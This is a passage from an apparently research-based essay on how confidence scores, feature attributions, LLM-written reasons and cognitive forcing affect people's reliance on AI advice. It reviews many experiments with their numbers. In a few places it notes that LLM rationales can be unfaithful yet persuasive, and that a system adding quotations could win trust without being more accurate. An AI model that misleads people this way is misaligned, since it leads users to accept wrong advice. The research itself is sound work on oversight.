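Yet people who saw the AI's confidence scores made no more correct decisions than people who didn't. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so knowing that it was unsure didn't help them make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that scores would be more useful to an expert who knows things the AI doesn't.

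They also tested explanations, and found that people who saw SHAP charts followed the AI about equally often at every level of its confidence, much like people who saw only its prediction. Results like this are often cited against explanations, but only nine people saw the charts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches in their five-group puzzle experiment. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer got 60.5% right, the most of any group, but the four assisted groups didn't differ significantly from one another. Probabilities didn't help on logic questions from a law-school entrance test, where people who saw them got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The AI often gave a very high probability to its wrong answers on that test, so the probabilities were a poor guide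 to which answers to doubt.

These experiments concern reliance and accuracy. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) also measured self-confidence, using a similar income task. In their first study, with 128 people working alone, about 91% were overconfident and fewer than 1% were underconfident. In their second, 159 people each made 20 predictions alone, learned whether they had been overconfident, and then made 20 more with or without AI.

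Telling people that they were overconfident didn't make them better calibrated when they continued working alone. People who answered first and then saw the AI's prediction and confidence score did become better calibrated than people without AI, but Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI, because people moved towards both its predictions and its confidence scores. Anyone who copies the answers and percentages of a well-calibrated AI will look well calibrated without learning anything about their own ability.

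### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Copying the AI's confidence is dangerous if that confidence is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to answer alone and then again with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on ten puzzles, and a label described its confidence as high, medium or low. The label was a good guide on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was backwards on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

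Accuracy rose by 20 points (18 to 23) after people saw advice with a good label, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when the label was backwards. People who had started with a wrong answer usually stuck to it if the AI gave the right one with low confidence. People also gave up right answers more often when the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence.

The good and bad labels differed more than labels at work are likely to. The good labels always showed whether the AI was right, which is much better than a calibrated score, since answers scored at 80% are still wrong one time in five. The bad labels were always backwards, which is worse than nearly any real system's. The good and bad labels also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference in results.

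Participants seemed to barely notice whether the confidence labels were good. They rated the usefulness of advice with good labels at 2.21 out of 4, and advice with bad ones at 2.09. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, so the level of confidence affected ratings far more than whether that confidence was well placed. Fregosi and colleagues also recorded people's confidence in their own answers, but used it only as part of a measure of reliance, so we can't tell whether good labels improved people's calibration.

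### A cautious AI as a teacher

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth about each. They then judged 100 more and saw an AI's output after each one. Finally, they judged new cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on the quality of their probabilities.

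All three groups saw output from the same AI model, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and how often the cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The typical gap (the square root of that error) therefore shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The other two groups hardly changed.

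The researchers described the novices' mistakes with the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + α × log(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the probability a person states and p is how often they turn out to be right to expect a blast. A perfectly calibrated person has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, the person's probabilities are too extreme. In the group that saw the cautious AI, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, which was small, a cell that these novices called 95% likely to be a blast really had about a 70% chance of being one at the start, and about an 83% chance by the end.

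The well-calibrated display failed because its confidence levels suited the AI's accuracy, which was much higher than the novices'. A model that is right 94% of the time should usually show very high confidence. The novices were right about 70% of the time and already gave extreme probabilities for almost half of the cells, so the AI's high confidence was a bad example for them to follow. The cautious AI's confidence levels were closer to what the novices' own accuracy justified.

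The apparent conflict with Fregosi and colleagues' result may come from how the AI's stated confidence was altered. Their misleading labels reversed the order, so they showed the highest confidence when the AI was wrong. The cautious probabilities kept the order and only moved closer to 50%, so people could still tell which cells the AI was relatively sure about.

But the novices don't seem to have used that information. All three groups became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, and the researchers found no sign that the cautious AI had taught people which cells were hard. Much like the finance workers who saw how the AI judged loans, the novices started out too sure of nearly everything and became somewhat less sure in general.

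An AI can also make people's calibration worse if it is more confident than they have reason to be. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after the AI was removed. The blood-cell experiment lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show how long the benefit of a cautious AI would last.

A cautious display may also be a poor choice while people are still using the AI. In earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with an AI that overstated its confidence, because they followed its good advice more often. A hospital training new staff to judge blood cells might therefore want a more hesitant AI than a hospital that only wants today's samples classified correctly.

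## What happens when the explained advice is wrong?

Following an AI more often makes people more accurate only if its advice is usually good. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that explanations would let people recognise and reject bad advice. A rival account is that people seldom study the explanations, but take a plausible one as a sign that the AI is competent and so accept more of its advice, both good and bad.

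We can test these accounts by looking at cases in which the AI is wrong. People who see reasons should accept less wrong advice than people who see the same advice without them if reasons expose mistakes, and more if reasons mainly persuade. In the experiments by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped factory workers overrule the AI's mistakes, but radiologists overruled slightly fewer mistakes when they had heatmaps.

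### Easy and hard biographies

The most direct test is *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024). Two hundred people read short biographies and chose each person's job from a list of five, which included teacher, professor and surgeon. They judged some biographies alone and then others with the AI's answer. About half the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer.

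The researchers analysed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and on which most people in a pilot study had disagreed with it. They measured how hard each one was from the answers of people working alone:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same job, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five.

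People with highlights accepted less wrong advice than people without them on the easiest biographies, but more on the hardest. The published estimates suggest the effect reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people would choose the same answer alone. So the highlights seem to have helped people spot mistakes they could probably have caught anyway, and to have made the AI more persuasive when people were unsure.

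The evidence for this reversal is modest (p = 0.039), and the matching pattern in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). Highlights also didn't remove the harm done by wrong advice. Even on easy biographies, people chose the AI's wrong answer more often than they would have on their own.

In an apparently opposite result, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes but not in small ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports their view that explanations make little difference on easy tasks, such as telling whether a film review is a rave, because people can do the task themselves. A large maze is hard because it takes a lot of work, but a highlighted path can still prove that there is a way out. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one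 job, and highlighting a few words can't settle which is right. The payments that reach fraud analysts are probably more like the hard biographies.

### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted how often an AI's advice led people to correct a wrong answer (a helpful change) or abandon a right one (a harmful change). They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP values with the AI's answer. The AI had been 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered its inputs to make it wrong on half the cars.

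On average, people made 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones. People who rated the AI as more transparent made more changes of both kinds, and the two associations were almost identical (0.174 for helpful and 0.173 for harmful). These overall results don't support Matschak and colleagues' conclusion that transparency increases harmful changes without a comparable increase in helpful ones.

The difference appears only when the researchers split these associations into parts. People who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were linked to harmful changes. Among people with the same trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. The parts add up to the total:

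−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173,

where −0.255 is the direct association, 0.211 is the part that runs through trust and 0.217 the part that runs through responsibility. For helpful changes, none of the parts was statistically significant.

People gave these ratings after the last car, so cause and effect could run the other way. Someone who had repeatedly dropped their own answer for the AI's might then describe it as clear, competent and responsible for the result. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes and 0.1 more helpful ones than people without, and chance could easily explain both differences. This is weak evidence that explanations persuade.

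Evidence from clinicians also suggests that explanations don't help people notice an AI's mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered the accuracy of diagnoses of acute respiratory failure by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help clinicians recognise the bias. The drop includes the effect of the bad advice itself, so it doesn't show that the explanations made the diagnoses less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written reasons led people to accept more right advice but not to overrule more wrong advice.

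### How people overrule an AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they decided whether to follow an AI. Half sorted biographies into the same five jobs, and half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning.

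Each person answered 16 cases alone and then again with the AI's advice, which was wrong on six. They saw a LIME explanation for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar past cases, each with the AI's answer and the correct one. The table combines the two tasks.

| | Right when alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, feature attributions | 73% | 88% |
| AI right, similar cases | 68% | 88% |
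| AI wrong, feature attributions | 40% | 21% |
| AI wrong, similar cases | 49% | 44% |

When the AI was right, people did equally well with both kinds of explanation. The difference between the two kinds came entirely from cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, people gave up 18 of the 31 right answers they had reached alone when they saw feature attributions, and 14 of 38 when they saw similar cases.

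Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the fall from 40% to 21% might have happened without explanations too. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fairer, but Chen and colleagues describe it as exploratory because they tested so few people.

They found that people drew on three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
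- Intuition about features. People rejected an answer if the AI gave weight to something they thought irrelevant, or missed a telling detail such as the word "adjunct" in a lecturer's title.
- Intuition about the AI's limits. People doubted an answer if the AI had been wrong about similar cases, or if it seemed to rely on someone's sex.

Feature attributions seem to have interfered with people's intuition about the outcome. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. The attributions also gave little sign of when a case was beyond the AI's ability. One clue was that the features for and against an answer were almost evenly balanced, but few people noticed this.

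The recordings suggest that persuasive explanations are only part of the reason people follow wrong advice. In 18 cases, people gave up a right answer after seeing feature attributions. They found the explanation convincing in 6 of these, said they were unsure and deferred to the AI in 8, and disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway in 4.

Similar cases helped mainly by warning people that the AI might be wrong. On 23 of the 78 occasions when the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people answered 20 of those 23 correctly. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its advice was right. On the other 55 occasions, people gave 23 right answers alone but only 14 with the AI, not much better than with feature attributions.

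Seeing examples that the AI had got wrong worked as a warning because it gave people new information. Guo and colleagues' proof that explanations can't help an ideal analyst covers explanations computed from the case and the AI's output, not ones that add the true answers to past cases. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no such benefit from examples. People in that experiment saw only examples that the AI had got right, so they could not get this warning.

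### Cognitive forcing

If people don't examine the AI's reasons, a designer can change the procedure. Hospitals have used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this technique to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and with what. A simulated AI gave advice with reasons, but failed to recognise the most important ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to ask for it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

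| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately, and that this loss offset most of the gain.

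The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best. It also doesn't show how much time they add. A 30-second wait on each of 500 payments would add up to more than four hours, though analysts would lose less time if they used the wait to study the payment.

People rated the systems with forcing as more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Welzel and Vincent (2026) likewise say that interface changes have had some success in reducing over-reliance, but have often made systems harder to use or less satisfying.

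A gentler form of forcing is to show only part of an explanation and leave people to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in tests on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that having people decide before seeing the AI's answer backfired when tested separately from the other forms of forcing. In theory, deciding first should stop the AI's answer from influencing how people read the case. As in the team's earlier experiment on reading time, participants predicted which students would drop out. The team randomly divided 300 people into four groups, who either decided first or saw the AI's answer at once, with or without feature explanations.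 The AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 students.

People who decided before seeing the AI's advice accepted more wrong advice than people who saw it at once (p = 0.001). By this estimate, someone who would accept 40% of wrong advice when they saw it at once would accept about 51% after deciding first. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance with either procedure, but they raised reported trust in the AI among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among those who saw the advice at once.

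People who decided before seeing the advice also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8 for those who saw it at once. The difference was about 10 seconds per student. Using the AI as a later check added much more time for the sleep scorers, because they had to score the whole recording by hand first.

These results may differ from those of Buçinca and colleagues because the AI made a different kind of mistake. When it overlooked the rice on a plate, anyone who had already looked at the plate could see the error. A wrong prediction about a student is much harder to spot, so people who have already decided may treat the AI's answer as a reasonable second opinion. Another possibility is that deciding first contributed little to Buçinca and colleagues' main result, which combined three designs. Professionals may behave differently. Spillner and colleagues cite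 an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, and showed them the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. The AI was right 92.5% of the time and gave no reasons, so the results concern only the procedure.

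| Share of all decisions | Advice at once | Decide first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake alone and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Over-reliance seems to fall from 2.1% to 0.9% when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. But people who had independently made the same mistake as the AI saw nothing to make them reconsider. Including them, 2.8% of decisions matched a wrong answer from the AI, more than when people saw the advice immediately. When the AI is wrong, its advice prompts only people who are already right to reconsider. The procedure works better when the AI is right, because the advice then contradicts only people who are wrong. Even then, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. The difference in total mistakes was not statistically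 significant.

### Advice on request

In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the photographs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it about 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same either way. People did worse with advice on request when the AI was right, because they often went without help that would have corrected them. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, though that difference was not significant by itself.

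People followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they couldn't decide. Advice on request therefore reduced over-reliance mainly by reducing how much advice people saw, rather than by making them more critical of it. It might save reading time for the same reason, but the researchers did not compare decision times.

In a third experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and a rating of how similar the two faces were appeared either automatically or on request. The rating was a single percentage, so it gave less information about the AI's reasoning than a feature attribution would. People asked for it only 13% of the time, and when they did, they followed the AI less often than usual. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the answer. Following the AI less often made them less accurate when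 it was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but can also lead people to reject more good advice. That fits the two experiments with requests better than the one in which people decided first, where they rejected good advice less often. They also cite a study by Papenkordt in which, by contrast, people given explanations on request followed good advice more often but did not follow bad advice any less often.

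### When a safeguard pays

A safeguard that makes people more sceptical of the AI can prevent mistakes when it is wrong and cause them when it is right. The net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong.

In this invented example, an AI advises an analyst to approve or decline each of 1,000 payments. The analyst normally accepts 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. With a safeguard, these figures fall to 90% and 40%. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and rejecting correct advice always leads to a mistake.

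| AI's error rate | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes caused | Net change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 25 more |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | None |
| 30% | 60 | 35 | 25 fewer |

In general, a safeguard reduces mistakes if

e > r / (r + w),

where e is the AI's error rate, r is the fall in acceptance of right advice and w is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice. Here the threshold is 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. The rough figures from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a loss of 5 points when the AI was right and a gain of 19 when it was wrong, give a threshold of 21%. Their AI was wrong 25% of the time, which is why forcing made so little difference overall.

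The threshold changes if some mistakes cost more than others. In the second fraud experiment, approving a fraud cost three times the value of the payment, and declining a genuine payment cost 0.8 times its value. Assuming payments of equal size, a safeguard that only prevented approved frauds and only caused genuine payments to be declined would reduce losses at any error rate above about 6%. If it instead prevented only declined genuine payments and caused only approved frauds, the error rate would have to be above 48%.

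Deciding first also took 10 seconds longer in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. If the safeguard added that much time to each payment, 1,000 payments would take almost three hours longer. At an error rate of 30%, that is nearly seven minutes for each mistake avoided.

Many experiments use an AI that is wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough mistakes to study. Matschak and colleagues raised the car-valuation AI's error rate from 2% to 50% by altering its inputs. A merchant with an accurate AI might therefore gain much less from a safeguard than these experiments suggest. But people tend to rely more on an AI that is usually right, so they may accept a larger share of its rare mistakes, which would give a safeguard more to correct.

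Spillner and colleagues suggest using the safeguard only when the AI is unsure, which can reduce both the mistakes it adds and the time it takes. Suppose the AI in the example is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 payments, and 80 of those mistakes are among the 200 payments on which it is least confident. Using the safeguard on every payment would add a net 25 mistakes, while using it only on those 200 would prevent 16 mistakes and cause 6, and would take a fifth of the extra time. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which wasn't the case for the law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

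## Do reasons written by language models have the same effects?

Most explanations in the earlier experiments were calculated from the model with methods such as SHAP or LIME. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, can instead write its reasons in ordinary sentences. Like feature attributions, these written reasons have mostly led people to follow the AI more often without reliably making their decisions more accurate. Written reasons seem more persuasive to people who know little about the subject, even when the AI is wrong.

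### Where the reasons come from

The number SHAP assigns to a mismatched address depends on how the fraud model's score changes when the address is revealed to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes simpler methods that delete or replace one word at a time and measure the change in the output. The resulting numbers can be poor approximations, but they come from measuring the model that gave the answer.

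A rationale written by a language model is just more generated text. Suppose someone shows a language model the payment that scored 560 and asks why it looks suspicious. The language model could write a convincing sentence about the mismatched address even if the address had no effect on the score, because nothing in this process checks the sentence against the fraud model. If the score had been 200, the language model could just as easily have written that the customer's account was three years old.

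Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to a reader) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer) and its utility (whether it helps the reader). An unfaithful explanation can still help an analyst who overlooked the mismatched address, even if something else produced the score. But the analyst can't learn from it that the model relied on something irrelevant. If a language model justified the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues described, it would probably mention religious words, and readers wouldn't learn that the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host".

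The reasons are especially disconnected from how the answer was reached in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). One model diagnosed photographs of skin. The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-4V, to explain each diagnosis, right or wrong, from the photograph. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's workings, so its reasons could match them only by coincidence.

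### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether the writing style of an explanation matters. 320 people predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. A quarter saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

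The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), and mildly persuasive explanations may also have had this effect. The increase was smaller with the extreme style, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off. Much of the extra reliance happened when the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

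The researchers predicted that persuasive explanations would weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, but found no good evidence that they did. Accuracy rose with confidence ratings to a similar extent in every condition. Like the earlier studies that used rating scales, this one measured only sensitivity.

Everyone learned the right answer after each decision, so this experiment also bears on Berger and colleagues' idea that explanations work when people get feedback. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% to 24% with persuasive ones. These differences weren't statistically significant, but there was no sign that feedback made the explanations useful. Twenty decisions may be too few for people to learn much.

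Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, although response times varied widely. The true delay was probably longer than the recorded one, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, and people could read it and study the case before then. On average, a quarter-second pause followed one word in four, so a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear. People who saw only the prediction were timed from the moment it appeared. The similar times in the other conditions therefore don't show that neutral or mildly persuasive explanations added no time.

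### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw a language model's answers to general knowledge and exam questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

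This is confidence in the AI's answer, not self-confidence. The two would be close for someone who knows nothing about the subject and adopts the AI's answer, and Steyvers and colleagues chose exam questions that most participants would find hard without help. They also selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People might have overestimated the models less on a more ordinary set of questions.

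The researchers partly corrected the problem by changing the explanations' wording. They took the probability each model internally assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see, and had the model open its explanation with language expressing low, medium or high confidence to match. People's estimates then came closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This method puts the AI's confidence score into words, so it has the same weakness as showing the score when that confidence is misplaced.

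### Lay people and doctors judging skin

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested both lay people and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw a heatmap, similar images or GPT-4V's written reasons.

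| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons had the largest effect both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At these rates, they would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. But the overall differences between the four groups weren't statistically significant, and the evidence that written reasons did more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was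 wrong is modest (p = 0.035).

One photograph showed a harmless but unusual mole that the AI called a melanoma. One of GPT-4V's reasons was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader can look for asymmetry and find some, without knowing how much asymmetry matters.

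Zewe reports in MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had written reasons. Average confidence rose about as much with written reasons (1.9%) as with the prediction alone (1.8%). But when the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written reasons than with the other kinds of help (p < 0.001). This effect would not show in an average over all 12 photographs, because the AI was wrong on only two.

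In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed in their diagnoses of a wider range of skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time unaided. The AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by about 18. The difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. That may be right, but the doctors had few correct answers to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't drop much. Lay people's accuracy could drop much further because it started at about 70%, on an easier task with two options.

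For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More students than doctors qualified as "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases that the AI also got right. A student who couldn't diagnose the other cases alone would count as deferential even without ever copying the AI. Expertise probably protects people against bad explanations, but this study doesn't show how much.

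The most favourable result for written reasons is that doctors' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49) than when they worked unaided (0.08; p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, the correlation was also higher with written reasons than with the other kinds of help. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors were wary of the written reasons and so thought harder. However, the published p-value for the 0.49 correlation suggests that it was calculated from only about 26 data points, in which case the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

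### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of a gain in accuracy. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One randomly assigned group worked unaided. Each of the other groups saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

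Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than unaided radiologists (5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those given the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasons but gave no significant benefit over working unaided, so length alone can't explain the result.

But asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses. It was right on 80% of the cases when it gave steps and 75% when it gave the plain diagnosis, so some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the steps (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the steps and 90% with the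 plain diagnosis, and the steps had no significant effect. The second check is cleaner but uses fewer cases, so it could miss a real benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists with the steps followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, while those with the list of five followed its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. But radiologists with the plain diagnosis followed wrong ones about as often as those with the steps, 25% to 31% of the time. The benefit of the steps over the plain diagnosis seems to have come from radiologists accepting more good advice, much as radiologists did with heatmaps in Senoner and colleagues' study.

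Step-by-step reasons also may not show how the model reached its answer. In the published example, GPT-4 named the disease in its first sentence and then listed the findings that supported it.

### Reasons that point to evidence

Written reasons may work better when they refer to something the reader can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. For each part of a bonus question, the players first agreed on an answer without AI help. They then saw two AI systems' answers, with confidence scores and written explanations, and gave a final answer.

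The teams were right 42.8% of the time alone and 81.7% with the AI. When an explanation cited specific clues in the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, one AI system gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the second answer because its explanation quoted the question.

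This is encouraging, because a quiz player can reread the question and see whether the clue fits. The Snapchat tags allowed the same kind of check. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the explanations. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may write better explanations for questions that are easy for it, where switching to its answer would be a good idea anyway. Every AI answer also came with an explanation, so the 12% comes from comparing one kind of explanation with another and doesn't measure the effect of having explanations at all.

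Explanations also seem to have had little influence on the teams' decisions. A researcher who watched the recordings attributed 55% of the teams' revised answers to agreement between the AI systems, 35% to the players' own knowledge and 4% to the explanations.

Players sometimes relied on the wrong features of an explanation. The best signs that an AI's answer was right were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in its explanation, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used similar words to the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A system that learned to add quotations to every answer could therefore gain trust without becoming more accurate.

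An AI can also show people its source material. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. They could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Some saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was, as a percentage.

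The researchers identified the passages whose agreement or conflict affected the model's certainty, then had the model describe them. This tied the reasons for uncertainty to the model more closely than most written reasons are. Yet people in all three groups named the documents as the most useful source. They used the documents less when they had written reasons, but went back to them when the reasons seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents, so the people who most needed to check the AI may have been the least likely to do so.

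In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. These changes made the AI's output matter more, but they also make the final experiment weak evidence of how people would judge claims without a time limit.

### Would stronger models change the results?

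Three of the six experiments let us compare people with and without AI help.

| Study | Unaided condition | Model that wrote the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | No | GPT-4o |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (mini version) |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, for people who decided first | GPT-4V |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes, a separate group | GPT-4 |
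| Gor and colleagues | Yes, each team's first answer | 16 systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Warren and colleagues | No | Qwen2.5-14B |

The main results of the three studies with an unaided condition are about accuracy and reliance, so they don't show whether written reasons save time compared with working alone.

All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Results that depend on how often the AI is wrong are the least likely to hold for newer models. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, the AI was wrong on one photograph in six, and written reasons added 2.9 points to the benefit of the AI's prediction. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong one time in 20, the reasons would add about 4.2 points.

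But the mistakes that remain could be harder to catch. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that highlights helped people reject wrong advice on easy biographies but made it more persuasive on hard ones. A stronger model presumably makes fewer mistakes on easy cases, and may argue more persuasively for the ones it makes on hard cases.

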